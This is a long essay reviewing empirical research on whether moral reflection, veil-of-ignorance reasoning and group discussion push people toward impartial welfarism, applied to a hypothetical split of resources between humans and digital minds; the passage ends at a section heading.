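A philosopher who concludes that eating meat is wrong, or that professors should give more to charity, has to give something up to act on that conclusion. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) asked professors at universities in five US states about their moral views and then about their own conduct. 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields responded, or 58% of those contacted. The questions about meat covered only mammals, to avoid disputes about fish and poultry.

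| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals with meat per week, on average | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate meat | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated giving 10% of income to charity as morally good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Share of income a typical professor should give | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
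| Share of income they gave in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The last two rows leave out people who answered zero. Only 9% of ethicists thought that a typical professor needn't give anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups.

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but only eight percentage points less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in strict abstention was clearer: 27% of ethicists never ate meat, compared with 13% of the other professors. Among those who did eat meat, roughly half of each group had eaten it at their last evening meal. The moral arguments may have persuaded a minority of ethicists to stop altogether while hardly affecting what the others ate.

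An even larger difference in views came with no visible difference in behaviour. Of the female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% rated eating meat as bad, compared with 7% of male professors outside philosophy born before 1960. Yet 38% of those women had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 37% of all other respondents. The group included only 27 women, so the true figure could be well below or above 38%.

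The gap between views and conduct may be wider than the table suggests, because people seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Even if those who reported one meat meal a week always had it in the evening, only about 14% would have eaten meat the night before, but 21% had. Ethicists showed this bias about as much as everyone else, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between groups much.

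Consequentialists followed the same pattern, although philosophers often associate vegetarianism with consequentialism. Among consequentialists, 58% rated eating meat as bad, compared with 53% of deontologists and 53% of virtue ethicists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Consequentialists were also no less likely to have eaten meat the evening before. Only about 14% of the philosophers chose consequentialism, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but it should have shown a large one.

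The results on charity are similar. Ethicists set the highest standard for how much a typical professor should give, but they gave about the same share of their income as professors outside philosophy. People who thought professors should give more tended to give more themselves, but the correlation was weakest among ethicists (0.33) and strongest among professors outside philosophy (0.62). Schwitzgebel and Rust also tested generosity directly by promising half of the people they contacted a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. The promise made no difference to ethicists' response rate, which was 59% with or without it. Among other philosophers, the response rate was 67% with the promise and 59% without.

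Across seven kinds of conduct, including voting, phoning one's mother and answering emails from students, ethicists scored an average of 4.4 out of 7, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5. Schwitzgebel and Rust think we can probably reject the view that ethicists behave better on average than other professors.

Other researchers later repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of issues, and on some they expressed more lenient views than other professors. The exception was meat, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less of it. The share of ethicists who never ate meat was 30%, close to the 27% in the American survey. But professors of every kind ate much less meat than the Americans had a decade earlier, and this difference was larger than any difference between ethicists and their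 colleagues. Culture or the passage of time seems to have affected professors' diets more than specializing in ethics did.

It is also unclear how much of the difference in views comes from studying ethics. Philosophers who don't work on ethics were more than twice as likely as professors in other fields to call eating meat bad, though their research gives them no special reason to think about it. They may have picked up the view from colleagues, or this too may be a selection effect. Gender doesn't explain the difference, because women were more likely than men to rate eating meat as bad and there were fewer women among the philosophers.

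A selection effect could also hide a benefit of studying ethics. Schwitzgebel and Rust raise the possibility that ethicists start out with weaker moral emotions than other people and that reflection brings their behaviour up to average. To test that, researchers would need to know what the same people were like before they studied ethics.

### Two readings of the gap

Of the ethicists, 60% rated eating meat as bad but only 27% never ate it, so at least half of those who rated it bad still ate it sometimes. One explanation is weakness of will. They believe what they say, but they like the taste or find it awkward to refuse what a friend has cooked. If so, their stated view is a better guide than their conduct to what they would want after idealization. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and that version of these ethicists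 would presumably have stopped eating meat.

Some evidence supports this reading. Of the respondents who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of the rest. People's moral views therefore seem to influence their diets somewhat, and habit and temptation could plausibly explain why the influence isn't larger. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already eat little meat may find eating it easy to condemn.

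On the other reading, many ethicists never fully accepted the view they expressed. They could see the force of an argument, or know what a thoughtful person in their field is expected to say, without committing to the view themselves. Organ donation is a useful comparison because agreeing to it takes so little effort. Among ethicists, 60% thought it was bad not to have an organ donor mark on one's driver's licence, compared with 42% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 68% of the ethicists had the mark, almost the same as the 69% of professors outside philosophy. Weakness of will is a less convincing explanation when the act requires no lasting sacrifice, although some people may still put off the paperwork.

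The gap may also be smaller than the percentages suggest, because a "bad" rating could be very mild. On the nine-point scale, 5 meant morally neutral and 3 meant somewhat bad, and ethicists rated eating meat 4.0 on average. Someone who thinks a steak dinner is slightly wrong and eats it anyway could be making a considered trade-off rather than being weak-willed or insincere. The twelve respondents who called eating meat "very morally bad" all reported that their last evening meal contained no meat. Perhaps firm convictions do change behaviour, and few ethicists have them. But some of the twelve may have given up meat before they adopted the strict view.

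Ethicists voted about as often as other professors, but their views about voting matched their conduct much more closely. Among ethicists, the correlation between how good they thought it was to vote and how often they voted was 0.36, compared with 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust think the simplest explanation is that reflection led ethicists to adjust their views to fit habits they already had. If reflection often works this way, idealized humans might become very good at justifying whatever they already wanted, including keeping the world's resources for themselves.

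We could tell weakness of will from half-hearted belief by asking people whether they would like help acting on their view. Someone who eats meat only out of weakness should welcome a treatment that removed the craving, and someone who gives too little for the same reason should be glad to have the money taken from their salary automatically. People who turned down such offers would show that they didn't fully share the view they had expressed. Schwitzgebel and Rust didn't ask about this, so we can't tell from their survey how many ethicists belong in each group.

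Weakness of will can't explain the whole gap between ethicists' giving and impartial welfarism, however. If every ethicist met their own stated standard for charity, their giving would rise from roughly 3.7% of income to only 5.9%. They may have named a standard they thought ordinary professors could be expected to meet, rather than the most that morality could ask. Even so, an impartial welfarist in the 100-unit case would leave humans with at most 0.1% of the world's resources, and few ethicists seem to hold anyone to a standard close to that.

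## Reflection and judgments in moral dilemmas

Unlike comparisons between philosophers and other people, experiments can rule out a selection effect, because the researcher decides at random who reflects. Most of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, and many of them test the "dual-process" model of the psychologist Joshua Greene. According to Greene, a quick emotional reaction makes people unwilling to push the man off the footbridge, and slower reasoning about harms and benefits can overcome it. Psychologists call the decision to push the "utilitarian" answer. Reflection should move people toward impartial welfarism if Greene is right and if people who give that answer share a utilitarian's concern for everyone's well-being, but there is reason to doubt both conditions.

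### Puzzles before dilemmas

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) asked people to judge dilemmas either before or after taking the original Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. They expected that working through the puzzles first would make people more reflective about the dilemmas.

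Participants then rated how acceptable it was to kill one person in three cases. One was the footbridge dilemma. In another, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured man who will die anyway. In the last, a mother hiding from soldiers must smother her crying baby, or the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby.

*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) found that people who did the puzzles first rated the killings as more acceptable, at an average of 3.77 out of 7, than people who judged the dilemmas first, who averaged 3.25. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations and only just statistically significant in a sample of 92 people. Among those who did the puzzles first, people who solved more of them also found the killings more acceptable (a correlation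 of 0.39). Both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so even the more reflective group leaned toward calling the killings unacceptable.

Later attempts to replicate the experiment's result mostly failed. Pereira ran one and collected the results of others, including Attie and Knobe's (2017) and Fereday's (2019).

| Study | People | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first |
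|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 82 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

Paxton and other colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but they seem to have compared only 17 people. Weighted by sample size, the five effects average about 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.15. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, also varied the order in two studies with 883 people in total and found no effect.

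One explanation for the failures is that too many people now know the puzzles. Pereira therefore used less familiar ones, such as how many of each animal Moses put on the ark (none, since it was Noah). The effect still didn't appear, even among participants who knew neither the puzzles nor the dilemmas. People who took longer over the survey were slightly less accepting of the killings (−0.16), the opposite of what Greene's model predicts.

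Solving a few puzzles may also not make anyone more reflective, in which case the failures are weak evidence about reflection. In *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, Byrd (2025) gave people from four sources a reflection test and ten thought experiments from ethics and other parts of philosophy. The order of the tasks affected their scores on the reflection test but not their decisions about the thought experiments.

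Psychologists have also tried other ways to make people think more or less. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from experiments with 14,003 people. The experimenters had rushed people, distracted them with a second task, depleted their self-control, or prompted them to think intuitively or carefully. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts, but it wasn't statistically significant, even for cases like the footbridge that should fit his model best. Some individual results point the other way. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, participants who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for those who had to wait, a difference that could be due to chance.

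Greene's model has better support from response times. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a recent critique of the model, describes an experiment in which some participants had to watch for a 5 in a stream of digits while they judged the dilemmas. This slowed their utilitarian answers. The result suggests that such answers take effort, but it doesn't show that more effort produces more of them.

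A second experiment by Paxton and colleagues may be a better model of moral reflection than the puzzles. Participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, and either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had extra time to think. This suggests that reflection makes people more responsive to good arguments, whatever those arguments support. It would lead idealized humans to impartial welfarism only if the best arguments favour it.

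### Reflection or arithmetic

Although the experiments are disappointing, many studies have found that people who do well on reflection tests give more utilitarian answers. This could be because they resist their first reaction. But the puzzles in the original test also require arithmetic, and people who are comfortable with numbers may give more weight to how many lives are at stake.

In *Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*, Spears, Okan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 452 people in Spain. Before judging three dilemmas, some took a reflection test and the rest took the Berlin Numeracy Test, which requires careful calculation but has no tempting wrong answers. One question is how often a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws (30 times, on average). The researchers told some people in each group when they had made a mistake, gave them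 a hint and let them try again. If overcoming a tempting error makes people more utilitarian, this feedback should have made people more utilitarian in the group that took the reflection test.

Spears and colleagues had people take one of two tests, one of them a numeracy test, before answering moral dilemmas. Some people got feedback on their test answers. Feedback improved scores on both tests, but it made answers to the dilemmas more utilitarian mainly among people who took the numeracy test. Without feedback, people who scored higher on either test gave more utilitarian answers. Spears and colleagues conclude that deliberate thinking matters more than correcting intuitive errors, though they grant that the numbers in both tests could have drawn people's attention to the numbers in the dilemmas. Since everyone took one of the tests, the experiment can't show whether taking a test makes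 people more utilitarian than taking none.

Other work also casts doubt on the role of tempting errors. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) found in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment* that puzzles without an obvious intuitive answer can predict utilitarian judgments just as well as puzzles with one. Byrd and Conway (2019) found in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles had stronger utilitarian tendencies, while people who did well on logic puzzles had stronger utilitarian and deontological tendencies. Idealized humans would be good at both kinds of puzzle. If the logic puzzles are the better guide, idealized humans would care more about saving the five and also more about not killing the one, and the tests don't show which concern would outweigh the other.

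### Two dimensions of utilitarian thinking

People can give the utilitarian answer for reasons that no utilitarian would accept. Someone may push the man because killing doesn't bother them much, rather than because they think five deaths are worse than one. Several studies have found that people with psychopathic traits, who tend to care little about strangers, are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In earlier work by Spears and other colleagues, callous people and reflective people both gave more utilitarian answers, but callousness and reflection were unrelated.

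The dilemmas also make the sacrifice easier to accept than it would be in the 100-unit case. In the submarine and the cellar, the victim will die whatever happens, so they lose very little by being killed, whereas the humans in the 100-unit case would have lived well if they had kept their resources. The mother in the cellar also saves herself. Someone could therefore approve of both killings without thinking that a large gain to some people justifies a grave loss to others.

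In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that research on dilemmas has covered only half of utilitarian psychology, and arguably the less important half. The distinction between instrumental harm and impartial beneficence comes from their two-dimensional model. They illustrate it with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. In 2017, disability activists stopped Singer from speaking to a student club in Canada because he defends killing some severely disabled babies, which is a view about instrumental harm. His arguments for giving to charity, which express impartial beneficence, had inspired the club.

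Kahane and colleagues created the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two separately. Its items cover particular demands that utilitarianism makes, rather than agreement with the theory itself, because many people like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they learn what it would require. People who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract also tend to endorse principles that conflict with them. A panel of philosophers helped review the items, and Kahane and colleagues then refined the scale and tested it against established measures of personality and values.

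The finished scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four are about instrumental harm. One is that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several other innocent people, and another is about temporary political oppression for the sake of people's well-being. The other five are about impartial beneficence. One is that you must sacrifice your own leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency. Another is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since we can live with one.

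*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* divides the five beneficence items further. Three concern duties to help others, one treats failing to help as no better than doing harm, and only one is about impartiality. A high score therefore mainly shows that someone believes in demanding duties to other people. The scale has no items about animals or digital minds, so it can't show whether anyone would extend those duties beyond humans.

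Among ordinary people, the two dimensions were independent and correlated differently with other traits. People who scored high on impartial beneficence had more empathic concern, identified more with humanity as a whole, cared more about future generations and were more religious. For people who scored high on instrumental harm, the reverse was true of the first three traits, and they also had more psychopathic traits.

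The link with humanity could matter for the prediction about digital minds. Someone who identifies with all of humanity is presumably more willing to make sacrifices for a stranger abroad, but might also be especially reluctant to see humanity lose its resources or die out. Kahane and colleagues didn't test this, and people who care about distant humans may also find it easier to care about digital minds.

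Among moral philosophers, by contrast, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence were closely associated. The obvious explanation is that philosophers know a theory on which everyone's well-being counts equally and nothing else matters, which implies that it is right to harm one person to help several. Idealized humans might make the same connection by reasoning clearly. But the association doesn't show that most philosophers accept both. It would also appear if a minority accepted both and a majority rejected both, which would fit the roughly three in ten philosophers who favoured consequentialism in the PhilPapers Survey.

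The separation among ordinary people may be less sharp than Kahane and colleagues suggest. Spears and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Conway and others, in which people who gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas also reported giving more to charity. Another study from the same year found that people with higher reflection and numeracy scores reported more giving or volunteering. Both studies rely on self-reports, but they are evidence against the view that utilitarian answers to dilemmas reflect only callousness.

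### Intuition, deliberation and impartial beneficence

Capraro, Everett and Earp ran the most direct test of whether reflection makes people more impartial in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*. In each of three studies, with 970 Mechanical Turk workers in total, they used a short text to encourage people to rely on either intuition or deliberation. Everyone then completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

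In the first study, the intuition group read that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions, and that feelings lead to emotionally satisfying ones. They then had to answer "by relying on emotion, rather than reason". The deliberation group read the same text with the roles of emotion and reason reversed. For the second study, Capraro and colleagues wrote a longer text that used the word "intuition", promised "better decisions" instead of satisfying ones, and told participants either to focus on their gut feeling or to think carefully about each question. For the third, they returned to a short text about emotion and reason that again promised better decisions. The first study was exploratory, and they registered their plans for the other two in advance.

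| | People | Instrumental harm: intuition | Instrumental harm: deliberation | Impartial beneficence: intuition | Impartial beneficence: deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 263 | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Study 2 | 246 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| Study 3 | 461 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

In every study, people in the deliberation group were more accepting of instrumental harm, by about half a point on average, and each difference was statistically significant. On impartial beneficence, the groups differed by at most 0.13 points, and the direction changed from study to study. Capraro and colleagues also tested whether the text affected the two dimensions differently. They found strong evidence that it did in the first and third studies, but the result narrowly missed significance in the second (p = 0.076).

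Across all 970 people, the difference in impartial beneficence was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. This makes a small sample a poor explanation for the null result. The texts may have had a small effect on impartial beneficence, but clearly not one as large as their effect on instrumental harm.

The texts still prompted only very mild reflection. Participants thought a little harder about nine questions, without hearing an argument or having time to reconsider. Impartial beneficence might take longer to change because it demands more from people. Capraro and colleagues suggest that favouring friends and family helped our ancestors to survive, and that partiality could therefore withstand deliberation. If so, idealized humans might remain partial even after much longer reflection, unless they came to distrust the preference because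 of its evolutionary origin.

The result on instrumental harm may be less solid than it looks. The texts mention reason and emotion openly, so participants could guess what was expected of them, and someone told to be logical may think that a logical person counts lives. There was also no group that read a neutral text. The studies therefore can't tell us whether deliberation raised support for instrumental harm or intuition lowered it. Nor did anyone have to act on an answer. Capraro and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants could give one animal an electric shock to spare five others, and their answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did. (The shocks were fake.)

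If further reflection had the same effects as these texts, though, people would become more willing to harm some for the benefit of others without becoming more impartial about who benefits. That combination doesn't lead to the 100-unit verdict. People who care mostly about humans could use this willingness to justify sacrificing digital minds for human benefit, even when the digital minds had much more to lose.

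### Permissible or required

Researchers usually ask people whether killing one person to save several would be acceptable. Utilitarians make the stronger claim that it is the best thing to do, and usually that it is required. Gouiran and Cova point out that reflective people in earlier studies were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but not more likely to call it required. In two studies by Royzman and colleagues, for example, reflection scores predicted the view that the sacrifice is permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29). They didn't predict the view that it is both permissible and required (−0.03 and −0.13).

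Royzman and colleagues think that reflective people hesitate to condemn either choice because they see more considerations on both sides. Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people are also more lenient about wrongdoing in general. To measure leniency, they wrote short stories about minor wrongs that leave little room for nuance. In one, a woman walks away from her dog's mess in a park because she is cold and doesn't want to go back for a bag. People who rate such acts as less wrong count as more lenient.

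In a study of 455 people, those who did better on the original puzzles and on logic puzzles were slightly more lenient (correlations of 0.10 and 0.15). They were also less likely to condemn people who refuse to make large sacrifices for others, such as someone who buys a house instead of giving the money to charity (−0.14 and −0.16). A utilitarian would condemn that choice, so reflective people gave less utilitarian answers on the question closest to impartial beneficence.

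The same study included dilemmas in which the person to be sacrificed was the decision-maker's own child, partner or friend. These test impartiality better than the usual cases, because a utilitarian must treat the child like anyone else. Reflective people were no more willing than others to approve of the sacrifice, with all correlations within 0.04 of zero. But the correlations were equally close to zero for the standard dilemmas, so the study didn't find the usual link between reflection and utilitarian answers even there.

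Gouiran and Cova's next study, with 428 people, gives Greene's view more support. It used pairs of dilemmas to separate concern for outcomes from indifference to harm. In one pair, a driver is about to hit a mother and her child and could swerve. In one version, swerving would hit an old woman, which means fewer victims. In the other, it would hit several schoolchildren. A callous person might approve of swerving in both versions, but someone who cares about outcomes would approve only in the first. The measure of utilitarian tendencies is

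*U* = share of "no" answers when harm makes things worse − share of "no" answers when harm makes things better

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that make things worse, and five of the ten that make things better, has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who approves of every act, or rejects every act, has a *U* of 0.

*U* scores correlated with doing well on logic puzzles (0.35) and with valuing open-minded thinking (0.30), although scores on the original puzzles made no difference. Leniency accounted for only about 14% of the link between reflection and *U*. A real concern for outcomes is a plausible explanation for the rest.

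But people can care about outcomes without being utilitarians. Deontologists can also think that hitting several schoolchildren is worse than hitting one old woman. When Gouiran and Cova asked whether the sacrifice was a moral duty, people who did well on logic puzzles and people who valued open-minded thinking were slightly less likely to say yes (−0.15 and −0.16). People who did well on the original puzzles were, if anything, slightly more likely to say yes (0.08). If idealized humans resembled the reflective people in this study, they might allow someone to give everything to digital minds, but they probably wouldn't require it.

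### Thinking about reasons

Puzzles and time limits affect how much people think, but they don't control what people think about. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked people to think about reasons that would justify their answers, which is closer to what philosophers mean by moral reflection. Participants in the comparison group went with their gut reactions.

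Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, which consisted of 12 stories in four versions each. The versions differed in whether acting would cause harm or prevent it, and in whether the benefits of acting were greater than the costs. From the pattern of answers, Ng and colleagues estimated three quantities: sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*), and a general preference for doing nothing (*I*). In a case like the footbridge, where acting breaks a norm but has the better outcome, the model gives the probability of approving as

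*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Consequences lead the person to approve with probability *C*. If they don't, norms lead the person to disapprove with probability *N*. If neither decides the answer, the person disapproves with probability *I*, out of a preference for inaction, and otherwise approves. Suppose *C* is 0.20, *N* is 0.30 and *I* is 0.50. The probability of approving is then 0.48. If reflection raised *C* to 0.25 and *N* to 0.40, that probability would be almost unchanged, at 0.475. Researchers who counted only utilitarian answers would conclude that reflection had no effect, although it had made the person more sensitive to both consequences and norms.

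Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in three experiments, with 165 people, 249 students and 503 people online. In the first, though, it had no significant effect on the usual measure, the share of utilitarian answers to cases like the footbridge. Sensitivity to consequences rose only in the second. In the third, a further group paused to think about their intuitions instead of their reasons and did not become more sensitive to norms. Differences in how long people took didn't explain the increase in norm sensitivity.

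In the first experiment, the people asked to think about reasons knew they would have to justify some of their answers at the end, while the comparison group knew they wouldn't. Expecting to explain themselves may have led people to choose answers that are easy to defend to a stranger, and "killing is wrong" is easier to defend than "I would push him". Ng and colleagues also didn't control which reasons people considered. But idealized humans would presumably have reasons for their views too, and there was no sign in these experiments that looking for reasons makes people abandon moral rules. The norms in question include rules that require people to prevent harm, so being more sensitive to them doesn't simply mean being more reluctant to act.

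*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies that use the same model, found that more reflective people are more sensitive to both consequences and norms. In the 100-unit case, consequences and norms conflict. A more reflective person might give more weight to the 100,000 units of well-being that digital minds could have, and also object more strongly to taking what living people need.

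## Impartial standpoints and group discussion

Philosophers who describe ideal reflection usually require more than slow thinking. Some ask people to set aside their own position, and others ask them to test their views in discussion. Psychologists have imitated both procedures.

### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls made the "veil of ignorance" famous in 1971. People behind the veil choose principles for a society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill, so they can't favour themselves. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, they assume they have an equal chance of being anyone the choice affects.

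Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Some participants first considered a dilemma from behind the veil and said what they would want for purely selfish reasons. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. In the simpler experiments, the control group judged only that version.

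The footbridge case involves six people, five on the track and one on the bridge. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has these chances of survival:

- if the man is pushed, 5/6, or about 83%
- if nobody pushes him, 1/6, or about 17%

A selfish person behind the veil should therefore favor pushing. Participants who had worked through these odds were more likely to approve of pushing in the ordinary dilemma. The veil had a similar effect in a dilemma where a hospital could take one patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims.

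In another experiment, American participants chose between an Indian charity that could cure two people of blindness for $200 and an American charity that could cure one. The researchers picked one participant at random and donated a real $200 to the charity that person had chosen (Suttie, 2019, *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*). Behind the veil, some participants first imagined having a two in three chance of being an Indian whom the money could cure and a one in three chance of being the American (Marketplace, 2020, *Want to be fair?*), so choosing India doubled their imagined chance of a cure. They chose the Indian charity more often than participants who had not done this exercise.

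Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance made Americans more willing to help strangers abroad. This result is relevant to impartial beneficence, which didn't change when Capraro and colleagues encouraged people to deliberate. But the researchers provided the $200, so participants didn't have to give up any of their own money.

The veil also makes people think about numbers, which could make them more utilitarian without making them more impartial. To test this, Huang and colleagues asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, while the control group did similar arithmetic with a 9 in 10 chance. The veil group still gave more utilitarian answers, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the effect. But the reversed odds gave the control group a selfish reason to protect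 the passenger, which may have widened the difference.

Members of the same team repeated the procedure in 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In two experiments, 414 and 1,256 people considered a doctor who could give the last ventilator to a 65-year-old who had arrived first or a 25-year-old who had arrived moments later. Whoever got it would live to 80. Someone with an even chance of being either patient would gain an average of 7.5 years if the older patient got the ventilator (half of 15) and 27.5 if the younger one did (half of 55).

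In the first experiment, 66% of the veil group then said it was acceptable to save the younger patient, compared with 53% of the control group. In the second, the figures were 61% and 53%. The difference was largest among people aged 60 or over, who had the most reason to identify with the older patient. Their support was 33% in the control group and 62% in the veil group, although only 110 people of that age took part.

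In the second experiment, 77% of the veil group wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator when they didn't know which patient they would be, but only 61% then called that morally acceptable. So at least 16% of the group didn't call their own choice behind the veil morally acceptable.

### What the veil assumes

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. But Harsanyi's veil has impartiality and the adding up of well-being built into it, and these are two of the disputed parts of impartial welfarism. If I have an equal chance of being anyone in a fixed group and want the best prospects for myself, I will want the group's average well-being to be as high as possible, and therefore its total too.

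The experiments therefore show what some people accept once a researcher has asked them to take this standpoint, not that people who reflect freely will adopt it. A mother could understand the odds and still think that equal odds are the wrong way to decide whether to save her own child. However, some participants applied their selfish answer to the moral question without being told to. They may have found the standpoint convincing or wanted to look consistent.

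Rawls didn't think the veil led to utilitarianism. As *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains, he assumed that people who might end up in the worst position would play safe and make that position as good as possible, a rule called "maximin". The ventilator case can't distinguish maximin from maximizing the average, because both rules favour the younger patient. Maximin does so because the worst outcome is dying at 65 if the younger patient gets the ventilator, rather than dying at 25 if the older one does.

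The two rules give nearly opposite answers about digital minds. Suppose that 100 humans and 100 digital minds already exist, and that each group divides its share of the 100 units equally among its members. If humans get everything, average well-being is 100/200 = 0.5. If digital minds get everything, it is 100,000/200 = 500. Someone who wants the highest average gives everything to the digital minds and accepts an even chance of being a human with nothing. Someone who follows maximin makes everyone equally well off, which requires

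*h* = 1,000 × (100 − *h*), so *h* ≈ 99.9

Humans then keep 99.9 of the 100 units, because digital minds need only 0.1 to do equally well. Even if idealized humans all reasoned from behind a veil of ignorance, their answer would depend on how much risk they would accept.

Bruno (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, tested veils based on both Rawls and Harsanyi with dilemmas about self-driving cars. The veil affected people's moral reasoning, but the effect seemed to vary with the order in which they received information. People also made less utilitarian choices when they were personally involved in the dilemma.

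### Who is behind the veil

Huang and colleagues placed only humans behind the veil. If idealized humans did the same, a selfish chooser would keep all 100 units for humans, having no chance of turning out to be a digital mind. Rawls's choosers know only what they share as "free and equal moral persons", in the words of *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*. A digital mind that makes plans and cares about justice might be such a person, but one that only feels bliss might not. People can't use the veil to decide whom to include, because they have to decide that before using it.

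Researchers also have to choose the odds of being in each position. Martin and colleagues criticize Huang's team for using uneven odds, and prefer to give people an even chance of being a passenger or a pedestrian. With nine pedestrians and one passenger, even odds treat the two roles equally but give the passenger nine times the weight of each pedestrian. The same choice arises with digital minds. If there were 999 digital minds for every human, someone with an equal chance of being any mind would have a 0.1% chance of being human, while someone with an equal chance of being either kind would have a 50% chance.

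Minds that don't exist yet are harder to place behind the veil, because the choice may determine whether anyone creates them. If the chooser might turn out to be a mind that never exists, and never existing counts as zero well-being, the chooser's prospects are best when total well-being is highest, which favours creating vast numbers of happy minds. If the chooser is certain to exist, their prospects are best when average well-being is highest, so a thousand blissful minds are better than a billion contented ones. On the strict person-affecting view, possible minds don't belong behind the veil.

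### Groups and dilemmas

Discussion might bring people closer to an ideal standpoint without presupposing the answer, because other people can point out mistakes and raise objections. Several experiments have found that it makes people's joint answers more utilitarian. In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curseu, Fodor and colleagues had 221 people judge ten dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups. Anita Keshmirian and two colleagues ran a similar experiment with groups of four or five, but also asked everyone to answer alone again afterwards. In both studies, groups were more willing than individuals to accept breaking a moral rule for the benefit of many.

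In Keshmirian's experiment, the shift didn't last. According to the main findings, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), discussion left individual judgments unchanged, and people agreed to group verdicts they didn't necessarily accept themselves. They were also less stressed after judging the dilemmas together. Perhaps the group made it easier to approve of a killing without giving anyone a better reason for it. In a review of such research, Keshmirian describes an earlier experiment in which pairs were more likely to agree to sacrifice one person for many if the researchers had first made them feel socially connected. This also suggests that company, as well as argument, can affect moral judgments.

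*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* suggests a larger role for reasoning. It separates the same three quantities that Ng and colleagues measured in individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no more willing to act. This suggests that groups don't become more utilitarian by caring less about moral norms.

Germar, in *Compromising on Moral Issues*, found evidence against any general shift toward utilitarian answers. In two preregistered studies, people judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and then alone again. They rated whether the utilitarian and deontological options were each acceptable and whether each was required. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had, which looks like a compromise that all members could accept. A group discussing the 100-unit case might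 similarly permit people either to give way to digital minds or to refuse.

Germar also found that groups moved toward the view most of their members already held, and that members' later private judgments changed. If most people in a group began by opposing a handover to digital minds, discussion would probably strengthen their opposition. Germar's finding about later private judgments conflicts with Keshmirian's result, so it is unclear whether discussing dilemmas in a group has a lasting effect.

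A lasting change wouldn't necessarily mean that the group had persuaded anyone, either. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus (2023) found that people who had helped make a group decision about sharing money behaved differently when they later decided alone. The difference appeared among members who had opposed the group's decision. In the chat records, the researchers saw signs of "moral balancing", in which people compensate for an earlier act or feel that it entitles them to be less generous.

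### Groups that divide resources

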